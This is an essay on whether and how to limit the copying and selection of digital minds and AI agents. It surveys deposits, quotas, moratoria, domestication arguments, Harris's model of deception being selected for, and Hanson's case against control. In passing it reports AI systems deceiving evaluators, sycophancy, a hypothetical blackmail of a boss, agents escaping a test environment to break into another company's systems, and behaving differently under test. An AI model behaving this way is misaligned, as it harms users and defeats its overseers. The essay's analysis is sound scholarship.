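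These minds would be adults from their first moment and could live for a very long time, but most would be gone in weeks. Shulman and Bostrom suggest two reasons to object. Dying young may be a great deprivation, or very unfair, when one could have lived long and others do. Death may also be bad in itself, in which case rapid turnover is worse because it causes more deaths per year of life. Either reason gives short-lived minds a strong claim on public money to extend their lives, which strains the fund further.

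A cap on how many minds may run at once would do nothing to slow the turnover, because the firm would never have more than 10,000. A quota on new minds per year would slow it. A deposit would too, provided that the money stays with the mind after its employer no longer wants it. The old mind could then go on living, and the firm would have to pay another deposit for each replacement.

Bostrom and Shulman also suggest a cheaper measure for today's most advanced systems. Developers should save the final state of each instance, or enough information to reconstruct it, so that somebody can revive the instance later. They think it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1% of a system's running costs on this. Storage benefits the mind only if somebody eventually restarts it, but whoever holds the file can also restart a mind that would rather stay off. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025)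 therefore raises the possibility of a right to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that objected to it.

### The baby machine

Shulman and Bostrom accept that a government would violate a basic liberty if it limited reproduction by humans as they are now. They propose testing a rule for digital minds by asking whether we would accept it for humans with the same abilities.

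If people could pour garden waste into a biochemical reactor and have a baby every few minutes, some would have enormous numbers of children they couldn't support, and the welfare system would soon go bankrupt. Shulman and Bostrom think human societies would probably restrict how fast people could reproduce. If that would be acceptable, similar limits on digital minds may be acceptable too. A rule that restricted anyone who can reproduce that fast would be consistent with Shulman and Bostrom's principle that a mind's moral status doesn't depend on what it is made of.

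The test works well against the charge of prejudice but is less secure as an argument for limits. A policy isn't right just because societies would adopt it, which is why Shulman and Bostrom state their conclusion conditionally. The comparison is also weak in one respect, because a baby needs many years of care before it can support itself, while a copied accountant can start work immediately. If copies support themselves and pay taxes, they don't threaten the welfare system, however many there are. The analogy fits best once wages have fallen so far that the copies have nothing left over to tax.

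The case for digital limits is stronger than the case for human ones in another respect. The parents in the story lose something important when the state restricts them, while a company stopped from ordering 10,000 copies of a worker loses some profit. Bostrom and Shulman add that firms and states may lack the affection that normally makes parents look after their children, and want rules that prevent the creation of minds without adequately good lives.

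Shulman and Bostrom name two ways to restrict reproduction and one way to protect elections. They describe each in about a sentence, although the details make a large difference.

Anyone who creates a digital mind might have to post a deposit large enough to meet its needs. A digital mind has no natural lifespan, so the deposit would have to pay for its upkeep indefinitely. If upkeep is $10 a year and savings return 5%, the deposit would be $200. This would stop people from making minds they can't support, but a creator with $3.4 trillion could still make all 16.8 billion minds in the table. It also wouldn't protect the fund if those minds kept their equal claim to a stipend. Covering a stipend of $20,000 a year at the same return would take a deposit of $400,000, and hardly anybody would copy minds in bulk at that price. A legislature therefore has to decide what a new mind is entitled to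 before it can set the deposit.

Permits can directly limit the number of new minds. With 100,000 permits for new claimants in a year, the payment to each person in the example would fall by about 1%, to $19,802. An authority then has to decide who gets the permits. An auction would favour the rich. If every existing mind received one permit a year, new minds would soon receive permits too, and the population would double annually. The authority would therefore have to set the total before dividing up the permits.

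In elections, someone who makes exact duplicates of themselves might have to share one vote with them. Someone who makes 999 copies would gain no voting power, because each member of the group would have a thousandth of a vote. The rule is hard on the copies, who lose nearly all their say because of a decision the original made. It also doesn't work for minds that a company designs from scratch, because the company has no vote to share. Such a mind would have either a full vote or none.

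### When the copy may be the same person

For the stipend and the deposit, Shulman and Bostrom rely on the example of babies. Babies are obviously new people, but an exact duplicate of a digital mind may be the same person running in a second place, a question the two leave open. They also discuss humans who could duplicate themselves, but draw a conclusion from that example only about voting.

If a duplicate isn't a new person, one person gets one vote and one stipend however many instances are running, so the state doesn't need to restrict copying to protect voting or stipends. But each instance still needs its own hardware. Bostrom and Shulman believe that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, other things being equal. If that's right, two instances in pain are twice as bad as one, even if only one person is suffering. The state could therefore allot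 votes by person but assess claims to help by instance. The case for a deposit holds whether or not a duplicate is a new person.

A limit on copying would also take less from a digital mind than a limit on having children would take from a human. Having a child is one of the most important things in many people's lives, while a limit on copying is more like a limit on how many jobs someone can hold at once.

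Copies diverge once they start living separate lives. It might be reasonable to treat two copies as one voter an hour after duplication, but after ten years they have about as much claim to separate votes as identical twins. Legislators would need to decide when a shared vote splits, and a politician could then make a million copies and wait for each to get its own vote. The vote-sharing rule therefore probably needs to be combined with a quota on copies, at least if copies can ever become full citizens.

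Officials would also need a way to count digital minds. Shiller describes a single model on a single cluster of chips that acts as a virtual friend to a hundred people. He counts a hundred minds because he is interested in the roles that digital minds play in people's lives, but someone counting models would find one. A quota means very little until officials choose between these methods, and an owner will prefer whichever gives the lower number.

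### Compliant workers

Bostrom and Shulman think that an AI capable of informed consent shouldn't have to work without giving it, but they doubt that consent reliably protects digital workers from abuse, even when those workers are as intelligent as human adults. A developer could engineer a mind to agree, or one unusually compliant individual could copy itself until it formed a huge exploited underclass, if employers wanted workers like that.

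Suppose an employer offers 1,000 digital minds a miserable job with no time off. All but one refuse. The employer hires the one that accepted, and it makes 999 copies of itself. All 1,000 posts then have workers who freely agreed to the terms, and an inspector who interviewed each of them would hear no complaints. An employer who can't find enough willing humans has to improve the job, but here the 999 refusals have no effect on conditions because copies fill the posts.

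The welfare argument and the argument from selection overlap here. The workforce has gone from almost entirely unwilling to entirely willing, although nobody has changed any individual mind's attitude to work. The case is fairly convincing because it assumes only that employers prefer workers who don't object, as many already do.

A deposit wouldn't help these workers, since a mind can have all the hardware it needs and still spend its existence on dreadful work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests minimum standards for the design of minds. A sentient mind might have to be able to express its interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons and say that it wants to leave. These standards would exclude minds built to be unable to refuse, but they would allow the compliant worker in the example, which can refuse but doesn't want to. Bostrom and Shulman have a stricter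 rule that does cover this worker. They think people should try not to make minds that will probably lead wretched lives, even if those minds would be glad to exist. But it's hard to tell whether a mind is miserable when it reports that it's fine.

Another approach is a quota on copies of any one individual. If the willing worker could copy itself only ten times, the employer would have to fill the other posts with minds that had refused, and would probably have to offer them better terms.

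### Preventing digital minds for now

Bostrom and Shulman thought in the *Propositions* that it was premature to call for government regulation, given how little anybody knew. The philosopher Bradford Saad treats ignorance as a reason to hold off creating digital minds at all. His *Three kinds of digital minds governance* distinguishes between preventing digital minds, protecting those that exist, and integrating them into society through contracts, property or votes. If the law protects every system with certain features, AI systems that would benefit from protection have an incentive to acquire those features. The number of protected minds could then outgrow anyone's ability to look after them, much as the number of recipients could outgrow the funds for a basic income.

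In *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance*, Saad argues for preventing the creation of digital minds for now. He thinks people care so little about digital minds that they would probably mistreat them on a large scale, and that even those who wanted to treat them well wouldn't know how. He also thinks that if digital minds were created now, protecting their welfare would conflict with the measures that keep powerful AI systems safe. In his view, prevention would be easier to design than a system of protections and would probably meet less political resistance.

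All of these reasons could weaken with time, which is why Saad wants prevention to last only until certain conditions hold. He describes four kinds of exit condition, which a government could combine:

- The risks have fallen far enough, for instance the risk of digital suffering on a large scale.
- Technology has improved, so that people can reliably monitor the welfare of digital minds or have plenty of computing power.
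- Researchers have learned enough to tell which systems are digital minds, what is good for them and whether their lives would be worth living.
- Society is ready, with institutions to protect digital minds, international agreements or democratic support for a different policy.

Saad doesn't choose among these conditions, though the policy's effect would depend mostly on which one is used. Democratic support could come after one election, while expert agreement that digital lives would be good could take much longer. Caviola and Saad found no consensus even on whether digital minds' welfare would be positive overall. Saad recognises that some conditions may be too vague to use, and he wants a way to revise them as evidence comes in. That flexibility is sensible, but it would also let companies with money at stake lobby for changes.

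In *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, Saad lists preventive measures milder than a ban. Most depend on markers of moral patiency, which are features that make a system more likely to matter morally, such as continual learning and having a body. A government could tax models according to their markers, or make developers liable for mistreatment and require them to carry insurance. It could also require further tests once a model passes some threshold, and stricter licences at higher thresholds. Developers might then design around the markers to avoid these measures. Saad acknowledges that they might also hide the markers or move abroad.

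Most of these instruments regulate what kind of system a company may release, so a company with a licence could presumably run a million instances. But Saad suggests that the tax could also rise with the scale of deployment, so that an operator would pay more for running more copies, much as it would under a system of deposits. None of these instruments would apply to agents without markers, so companies could go on copying those agents without limit.

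The experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed had mixed views on a moratorium on digital minds until 2040, but leaned slightly in favour. Supporters said it would give people time to prepare and indirectly benefit AI safety. Opponents worried that it would delay building in safety measures, and that digital minds might then arrive in a more dangerous situation. This second worry is especially serious for provisional prevention if companies keep building data centres while it lasts. The first digital minds would then have much more hardware to spread onto when the exit conditions are met, and the doubling in the basic-income example could continue for longer before anything stopped it.

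## The case for controlling what is selected rather than how many copies exist

Permits, deposits and moratoria limit how many agents or minds are created. Several writers think the number matters less than who chooses which systems to copy, and by what standard. The Price equation supports them up to a point, since population size doesn't affect how quickly a favoured type gains share. Changing the standard for choosing can reverse the direction of change, which a cap on the total does not alter.

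Boudry and Friederich give the fullest philosophical version of this view in *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), a reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but deny that this reveals much about what the systems will be like. Dog breeding meets the same conditions even when the breeder keeps the calmest puppy from every litter.

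Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks switches definitions halfway through his argument. He starts from three minimal conditions, which cover deliberate breeding, and ends with a conclusion about selfishness that holds only when nobody directs the selection. Hendrycks says in an appendix that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree with him about the three conditions, but they think the difference determines whether selfishness is the likely result.

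### More and less Darwinian processes

Boudry and Friederich borrow their framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who proposed in 2009 that evolution can be Darwinian to varying degrees. He compares populations along several dimensions, including how faithfully individuals copy themselves, how far their success depends on their own features rather than luck, and whether small changes in design bring small changes in fitness or sudden collapses. Most computer viruses are a marginal case, because some spread more than others but nothing introduces variation into their code.

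Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is far from the standard case. Companies borrow features from rivals and from open models, so lines of descent mix. Engineers sometimes replace a whole design at once. Most importantly, they use foresight in choosing which changes to try and which results to keep. Boudry and Friederich consider the second choice more consequential, because even if the changes are random, an intelligent selector can keep only the ones it wants.

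The point about borrowing is weaker than the point about foresight. Borrowing mixes lineages, but it doesn't prevent a trait from taking over. If every company copies a feature because it sells, the feature spreads faster than it could through descent alone.

### Domesticated and feral AI

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, since most choose their own mates. A domesticated animal that escapes and breeds without human control has gone feral. Boudry and Friederich regard today's AI as domesticated by the same standard of human control, because people decide which systems to develop, approve and release. Even when developers use evolutionary algorithms, they control the environment in which the algorithms run.

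Boudry and Friederich's main example is dogs. Breeders favoured meekness and obedience, and if a dog attacked people, they killed it or kept it from breeding. This severe selection produced the opposite of selfishness. Pit bulls and other fighting dogs, which people bred for aggression, show that the outcome depends on what the breeder wants. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe". An army that kept full control of its AI systems and bred them for lethality would have domesticated AI in their sense.

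That concession matters for limits on copying. Much of what Hendrycks fears comes from companies and armies that knowingly choose ruthless agents because ruthless agents win. A ban on self-replication would not affect these organizations, since they copy the agents rather than letting the agents copy themselves.

Boudry and Friederich add that even if AI systems escaped human control, they might not evolve blindly, because intelligent systems could plan their own evolution. Over the past few centuries, people have reduced the influence of natural selection on their own species, on farm animals and on their languages and laws. Boudry and Friederich expect greater intelligence to continue this trend, and they ask why a superintelligent system would submit to a process as clumsy as natural selection.

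This reasoning confuses an individual's foresight with control over a population. Even if a thousand agents each planned their successors brilliantly, those that planned more successors would still produce most of the next generation. To prevent that, the agents would have to agree on a common plan and enforce it, which is the same problem humans face now.

### What a market breeds

Even if every company chooses its systems with foresight, the market as a whole may produce something that nobody chose. Boudry and Friederich take this possibility seriously and respond with examples from two older technologies.

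Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. Passengers care about safety, regulators set standards, and a disaster can ruin a company. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became one of the safest energy sources, measured by deaths per unit of energy, although some early critics predicted that competition would weaken its safety standards. Boudry and Friederich conclude that competition needn't make a technology more dangerous, provided that the pressure on companies comes from sources such as customer demand for safety, strict regulation and liability law.

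They expect similar pressure on AI companies to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit. Boudry thinks the results are already visible in systems that are obedient, helpful and often annoyingly cautious or sycophantic.

The comparison has limits, two of which Boudry and Friederich discuss. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as loss of coolant, while general-purpose AI can go wrong in countless ways. Engineers also understand reactors far better than they understand the inside of a large neural network. Boudry and Friederich don't think either difference favours selfishness. Wide use means many people test a system against many standards, and farmers bred plants and animals for millennia without knowing genetics. The farmers did have accidents, including potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous.

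A more serious difference is who gets hurt. An airline's customers are on the plane when it crashes, so they have a strong reason to pay for safety. Someone who buys a ruthless sales agent may profit while it harms strangers. We can expect customers to select against agents that harm them, but courts and regulators have to supply the pressure to protect everyone else. The aviation example is therefore reassuring only where those institutions work about as well as they do for airlines.

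### The exchange in PNAS

In July 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published Boudry's letter *Domesticated, not feral*, which condensed his essay about the multiplying brooms. It also published a reply by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who had argued in "Evolvable AI" for restricting AI replication. Both sides think uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is and how far to trust breeding.

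Müller and colleagues had objected that the domestication argument assumes central control. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, which looks to them more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that farming never had central control either, since thousands of people, often without any plan, produced the crops and dog breeds of the Middle Ages. He adds that breeders with different tastes select for different traits, which should make AI less likely to converge on one power-hungry type.

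He is right about traits on which owners disagree. Suppose cautious and bold agents are equally common. Half of all owners make two copies of each cautious agent and one of each bold agent, and the other half do the reverse. Neither type gains overall. Now suppose the owners disagree about every other trait, but each makes 10% more copies of agents that flatter them. If flatterers start as 10% of the population, they make up about 55% of it after 25 rounds of copying. Having many owners does not prevent this, even if none of them wants a population of flatterers.

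Müller and colleagues also pointed out that selection continues after a company releases a model. The company may prefer docile systems, but platforms want engagement and criminals want agents that get past filters. Boudry classes all of this as breeding by humans, some of them with bad intentions, and compares it to tobacco companies designing addictive cigarettes. That classification seems correct, and it means that a rule against self-replicating agents wouldn't cover these cases, because a person makes the copies.

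Boudry argues that breeding AI for cognitive ability doesn't have to erode human control, and gives chess programs as an example. Programmers have selected them for ability for decades, and they now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control. He thinks a desire for self-preservation or dominance has to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

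Chess programs are a good counterexample to the claim that ability by itself creates a wish to escape, but they are a poor guide to advanced agents. As Boudry and Friederich themselves point out, a chess program has a narrow, short-sighted goal and no conception of what it is or how people trained it. They also describe a widespread expectation that developers will build systems with this kind of awareness because it makes them more powerful. An agent that understands its own situation could treat a permission check, which a chess program never encounters, as another obstacle to its goal.

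In their reply, Müller and colleagues stress that evaluators of complex AI can judge only its outward behaviour, or what biologists call the phenotype. Behavioural tests can easily miss rare, catastrophic failures.

Tests can easily miss a rare fault. If an agent fails disastrously on one task in a million, a test of 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. If operators then run 30,000 copies and each completes 100 tasks a day, they should expect three disasters daily. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that AI breeders will probably have to work from surface features and that this carries some risk, but he notes that dog breeders always worked this way until modern genetics. However, a dog breeder who missed a rare fault had a few bad litters, while an operator can run the same faulty agent in thousands of places the same day. The number of copies therefore matters here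 even if selection never changes anything, and a slow release would limit the damage.

Müller and colleagues wrote that AI systems already show deceptive skill, and that hidden triggers can survive ordinary safety measures. Boudry thinks it is premature to call this deception, because language models learn from human writing and continue whatever story a prompt sets up. A scenario about a rogue AI therefore produces rogue behaviour. He adds that laboratories retrain models that behave badly, so deception seems to hurt a model more than it helps.

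Müller and colleagues reply that it makes little difference whether deception evolved or came from training, because either way it gives a system leverage over people. With that leverage, the system might become able to make copies that vary and pass on their differences, and evolution without human control could begin.

Boudry then narrows the term. When a moth's wing pattern fools a bird, more copies of the moth's genes survive. He sees no similar gain for a deployed language model, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. That is plausible for a single conversation but much less so across successive versions of a model, because developers decide which versions to release and build on partly by how well they perform in evaluations. A version that looks better than it is could have more successors for that reason alone.

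Commenters under his essay brought up an incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This fits badly with his picture of AI that waits until somebody asks it for something. But breaking out while pursuing a task doesn't make agents an evolving population.

Müller and colleagues apply the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They want policymakers to act without waiting for certainty and to address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

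Boudry distrusts the precautionary principle because it tends to ignore the harm that precautions do. He says opposition to nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine. He acknowledges that some critics of the principle make an exception for catastrophic and irreversible risks. He also doubts that AI researchers are the right experts to ask, since biologists and psychologists have studied what it means for something to have goals. This objection is weaker against a reply whose authors include two biologists.

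The declaration's requirement that precautions be cost-effective may help settle part of the dispute, because it means the principle supports cheap measures more strongly than expensive ones. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, which Boudry endorses, would stop few useful products. Requiring human approval for every new instance would cost far more, so the principle supports it much less.

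Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", a reference to the city where COVID-19 was first detected. Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, while AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues say he misread their point, which was that people knew the possible routes to a new pandemic beforehand and could have regulated them more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped all those routes, and he expects feral AI to be just as hard to predict.

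Boudry nevertheless thinks feral AI will probably appear eventually, through accident or malice. Escaped agents might struggle at first. According to *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, domestication can leave organisms less able to thrive in the wild, yet many have established themselves there. Boudry expects defenders, with help from docile AI, to keep feral agents in check much as they do computer viruses.

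### Harris's model of designed descendants

Harris provides the mathematics for this side of the debate. In his model, programs propose their own successors and humans decide which ones to run, which preserves what Boudry and Friederich consider essential to domestication. The model also shows that harmful traits can spread while humans remain in control.

Because biological mutations are small and roughly reversible, biologists often picture evolution as wandering across a landscape. Harris replaces the landscape with a branching tree, in which each program designs its successors and no lineage returns to an earlier program. The number of possible programs that fit into one terabyte of memory has more than two trillion digits, so the tree never runs out of branches.

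Write Q(n, m) for the probability that program m proposes program n as its successor, and f(m) for the computing power that humans allocate to m's descendants. The amount of program n in the next generation is then

y(n) at time t + 1 = Σ over all m of Q(n, m) × f(m) × y(m) at time t

Humans set f but have no control over Q, because they can't dictate what a program will propose and can only decline to run it.

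A fit program may still design poor successors, which is why Harris judges it by its lineage exponent. If one unit of program n has Z(s) units of descendants after s generations, the exponent is

g = limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows

The lineage with the higher exponent eventually takes over. Because the exponent is a geometric mean, bad generations lower it more than they lower an ordinary average. Suppose one lineage alternates between a fitness of 4 and a fitness of 1, while another stays at 2.2. The first has the higher ordinary average, 2.5, but after ten generations it has grown 1,024-fold, while the second has grown about 2,656-fold.

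A descendant's exponent can never be higher than its parent's, because the parent's exponent already reflects the best that any of its descendants will do. Lineages whose exponent has dropped below that of the original program can do well for a while, but their share eventually shrinks towards zero. An official who looks only at which agents are spreading this year could therefore worry about the wrong ones.

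### The locking condition

Mean fitness can fall in this model because selection needs variation. If each program proposes only one successor, slightly worse than itself, humans have nothing better to choose and mean fitness declines.

Harris calls his remedy "η-locking", where η (eta) is the minimum probability that a program produces a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as its source and produces only copies like itself. If fitness also has a finite ceiling, average fitness converges to that ceiling, and almost the whole population ends up arbitrarily close to it.

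Suppose the fitness ceiling is 10 and η is 0.1. Unlocked programs lose at least a tenth of their offspring to locked lines in each generation, so as a group they can grow at most ninefold. A locked line with a fitness of 9.5 keeps all its offspring, so it grows 9.5-fold and outgrows them. The unlocked programs keep exploring, and whenever they produce a fitter program, some of its offspring become locked at that higher fitness.

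Under a weaker condition, where each program has a probability η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, Harris can guarantee only that the long-run geometric mean stays above η times the ceiling. With the same numbers, that is 1 instead of 10.

Developers do something like locking when they keep running an old model unchanged. This protects against bad successors, but it also preserves whatever quality humans are rewarding, whether or not they meant to reward it.

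### When deceiving the evaluators earns more copies

Harris then assumes that a program's fitness has two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate it:

f = f_C + f_D

He also assumes that the two parts evolve independently, so a deceptive program is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. With locking and a fitness ceiling, the population converges to the highest possible total, which requires both parts to be at their maximum. Selection therefore favours capability and deception together.

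Any reward for deception leads to the same final result, but a smaller reward takes longer. Suppose fully capable honest programs get 10 units of computing power and equally capable deceptive ones get 12. Deceivers that begin as one in a thousand make up half the population after about 38 generations. If they get only 10.1 units, this takes nearly 700 generations. The second case is hardly a concern when a generation of models lasts several months, but the first might be if agents rewrite their own prompts every day.

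In the model, deception spreads because evaluators give more computing power to programs that fool them, even though humans fully control reproduction throughout. No program has to want anything for this to happen, which answers Boudry's point that a language model gains nothing by deceiving people.

The result depends on the assumption that capability and deception are independent. If deception takes effort that a program could have spent on its work, the most deceptive program may not be the most capable. For example, if the best honest program scores 10 and the best deceiver has a capability of 9.5 and gains 0.1 from deception, the honest program wins by 10 to 9.6. Harris's theorem doesn't cover that case, and nobody has shown whether real systems are closer to it or to independence. He also leaves out communication between AI systems, coalitions, the merging of codebases and any reaction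 by the systems to human behaviour. Omitting merging is a considerable simplification, because companies constantly borrow from each other.

### Bounded fitness and objective tests

Harris provisionally advises humans to put a bound on fitness and to base it on objective criteria rather than human judgement.

Without an upper limit on fitness, the offspring of each new record-breaking program could outnumber all earlier programs. If most of those offspring are useless, useless programs can make up most of the population in every generation, even as average fitness grows indefinitely. In one example, 10% of a program's offspring could be locked copies, 1% could continue the improvement and 89% could fail. With both locking and a limit on fitness, the share of failures shrinks toward zero.

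Bounding fitness means limiting how much computing power any one program's descendants may receive, which is very close to a quota on copies. This approach therefore also relies on quantitative limits, but uses them to make selection predictable. Below the bound, better-scoring programs still get more copies.

Harris also shows that steady selection is good for people only under further conditions. If the average benefit to humans varies smoothly with fitness and has finite limits, the expected benefit settles at its value at maximum fitness, which could be high or low. If a single program could do unlimited harm, it isn't enough for almost all programs to be safe.

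Under objective criteria, computing power might be awarded for performance on a well-defined computational task, for example. Harris thinks automated scoring could remove the pressure to deceive human evaluators, though he accepts that programs might still find ways to score well without doing what people wanted. The digital organisms that evolved to reproduce slowly under test and quickly afterwards complicate his advice, because the measurement they evolved to pass was automatic. Without human evaluators, programs may learn to fool the automated test instead.

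Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a more general reason to doubt that any score can capture what people want. He cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Schools focused on exam results teach to the test, and scientists judged by their number of publications split their findings into many small papers. Most human values are also implicit, so nobody could write them all down for a machine to score.

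He draws on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who held that achieving a goal usually means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits. Maximising a single number leaves out most of those variables. Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market had this fault, since it charged agents for text and their accuracy collapsed.

Objective tests work best where people can state exactly what they want. A program that checks mathematical proofs line by line is hard to fool, and a valid proof is most of what its users want. No comparable test exists for an agent that advises patients or negotiates contracts. For such agents, a developer might follow Ashby more closely by requiring a minimum standard on many tests and choosing at random among the systems that meet all of them. Systems that passed would have equal fitness, so they would gain nothing by scoring higher on any one test. The developer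 would give up some performance, which is hard to ask of a company with competitors.

### Selection for usefulness

Heylighen is nonetheless not very worried about today's language models. He traces values to living things' need to maintain themselves, which biologists call autopoiesis. A thirsty animal looks for water, but if a data centre loses power, the language model running there stops and staff have to restore the supply. Natural selection gave animals drives to survive, compete for resources and dominate rivals because animals without these drives left fewer descendants. People, however, select language models for usefulness and supply their goals through prompts. Like Boudry and Friederich, he sees no reason for such systems to seek power.

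Heylighen thinks selection for usefulness has harmful effects. It favours sycophancy, and chatbots that agree with everything have encouraged delusions and even suicide in some users. A model might also do something unethical to help its user, such as finding material to blackmail a boss who is about to fire the user. Heylighen relies on training and built-in rules to prevent this. He also expects models to absorb ordinary morality from human texts, because most authors write what their readers will find acceptable.

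His trust in those texts is in tension with Boudry's view that models produce deceptive outputs because they learn from writing full of human faults. Both descriptions of the training data are probably accurate, so the data alone can't show that a model will behave well. How it behaves also depends on which learned behaviours users and developers later reward.

Heylighen's stronger argument, about self-maintenance, applies only to systems that people keep running. An agent that could copy itself onto rented servers and pay for them from its own earnings would need a steady supply of money and computing power. Agents that secured this supply would produce more copies than agents that didn't, and selection could begin to produce the drives that he thinks language models lack. His reasons for trusting present models are therefore also reasons not to give agents the ability to copy themselves.

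## The case against limits on reproduction

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, thinks people should let digital minds multiply and change as they see fit. He thinks strict control of such minds looks a lot like slavery. He also believes that human culture is decaying because too little selection acts on it, and that a fast-growing digital population could provide more. He therefore hopes for selection among AIs, which Hendrycks and Müller and colleagues treat as a danger.

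### Digital minds as descendants

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argues that AIs will be our descendants, not the hostile tribe or alien invasion that people tend to picture. He counts whatever codes for behaviour as "genes", and he thinks most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AI systems human tendencies such as friendship, laughter and respect for law, and AIs that help to build later AIs will tend to pass these on. On this view, anyone who holds AIs back because they are strange is working against their own descendants.

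Hanson compares limits on copying AI agents to a ban on leaving Earth. Space is much bigger than Earth, so settlers would eventually outnumber the people who stayed, and might attack them. He thinks it would be a mistake to keep everyone at home for that reason, because the settlers don't exist yet and will be the descendants of people now on Earth.

Parents can teach their young children but can't stop them from changing the culture as adults. Hanson wants digital minds to have the same freedom. He says complete alignment would require minds that are "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled". He doesn't think poverty alone would make them slaves. He considers a digital housekeeper that works for bare subsistence free as long as it and others like it may develop their own culture.

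By that test, many limits on copying are not slavery. China's one-child policy was a grave intrusion into family life, but it didn't turn parents into slaves. Digital minds under a strict quota could still choose their work, argue about religion and reject their makers' opinions. Hanson's charge does apply to limits that work by controlling what minds want or believe. It also applies to owners who treat minds as property, whether or not anyone limits copying.

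Hanson's claim that AIs are our descendants is harder to defend. He bases it on the human tendencies they share, but he also expects digital cultures to change quickly under selection. Bostrom warned in 2004 that competition may eliminate friendship and art where they don't help minds to multiply. The more freely digital minds evolve, the less they may have in common with us. Hanson can answer that our human descendants will also hold values that would shock us. But unlike software, they will still have human brains, which will probably keep most of them attached to food, company and children.

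He adds that natural selection "does not approve" of people who favour their own generation over later ones. Such selection may explain why parents love their children, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to welcome a future they expect to be bad.

Hanson doubts that free digital minds would exterminate people. Farmers didn't wipe out all foragers, industrial societies haven't wiped out traditional farmers, and humans would start out owning most of the capital. In Wilbin's summary of their podcast interview, the computer scientist David Duvenaud argues that humanity could lose power without being exterminated, even if AIs faithfully follow their operators. He says that states came to respect educated, free citizens because they needed such citizens to compete, and that this need may soon end. Duvenaud puts the chance that humanity will lose much of what it values by 2100 at 70–80%. That is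 one person's estimate, but his argument weakens Hanson's point about capital, because property protects its owners only while somebody enforces their rights.

### Freeing digital minds or not making them

Others share Hanson's discomfort. Mawhorter argues that artificial general intelligence has a right to freedom, and rejects the objection that AIs have no souls. He points out that people once used religious doctrine to deny that the indigenous peoples of the Americas had souls, and so to excuse enslaving them.

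Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, use a detailed story to show what controlling a digital mind might involve. Around 2080, a company builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Before selling copies of her, the company tests and corrects her for millions of subjective years. It gives her fake opportunities to escape and copy herself, and erases her memory if she chooses badly. When she starts to believe that humans shouldn't dominate AIs, it deletes the belief. It also makes her averse to copying herself. Bradley and Saad find ten kinds of wrong in this story, including destruction, deception, brainwashing and exploitation.

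They nevertheless reach almost the opposite conclusion from Hanson. They argue for delaying such systems until developers can align them ethically, so that nobody releases unaligned minds. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, takes a similar position. According to *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, the institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration states that nobody should design AI systems that deserve personhood.

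If controlling Emma is wrong, a society can avoid the wrong by freeing minds like hers or by never making them. The comparison with slavery is no reason to prefer one option over the other. To show that people should make digital minds and let them multiply, Hanson needs to show that something valuable would be lost otherwise.

### Cultural drift

Hanson argues that digital minds could rescue cultural evolution. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares a culture to a car, which stays on the road only if the driver can correct its course faster than bends and bumps push it off. Variety and selection keep a culture on course, while rapid change in its surroundings and drift in its own norms push it off.

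Three hundred years ago the balance was good because humanity had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, all reluctant to change, and war, famine and disease removed those whose habits stopped working. The world's population took about a thousand years to double. Now the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, a single elite culture has absorbed most of the variety, and cultures rarely die out.

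Hanson uses "selection" for changes in norms that happen because groups with some norms survive and grow better than groups with others, and "drift" for changes with any other cause. In his account, some drift is random, as when activists win changes that have nothing to do with whether a society will last. The rest is a return to an older human nature that farming societies had suppressed, with more leisure, travel and democracy and less work, war, religion and fertility. Geneticists use "drift" more narrowly, for random change only. In the Price equation, most of what Hanson calls drift belongs in the second term, which covers change between parent and offspring.

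*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* explains that Hanson starts from the claim that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and that he thinks the same is true of cultures. Technological progress doesn't reassure him. Products keep improving because a firm can try a new one on its own, but a couple can't easily change what everyone around them expects about careers, schooling and family size. His main evidence of cultural drift is falling fertility, though he also suspects it is behind rising mental illness, overregulation and overspending on medicine and education.

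He expects the world's population and economy to shrink and innovation to stall. Insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim, whose populations double every twenty years, would then take over within a few centuries. At that rate, a group of one million would grow to about 33 billion in 300 years if nothing stopped it.

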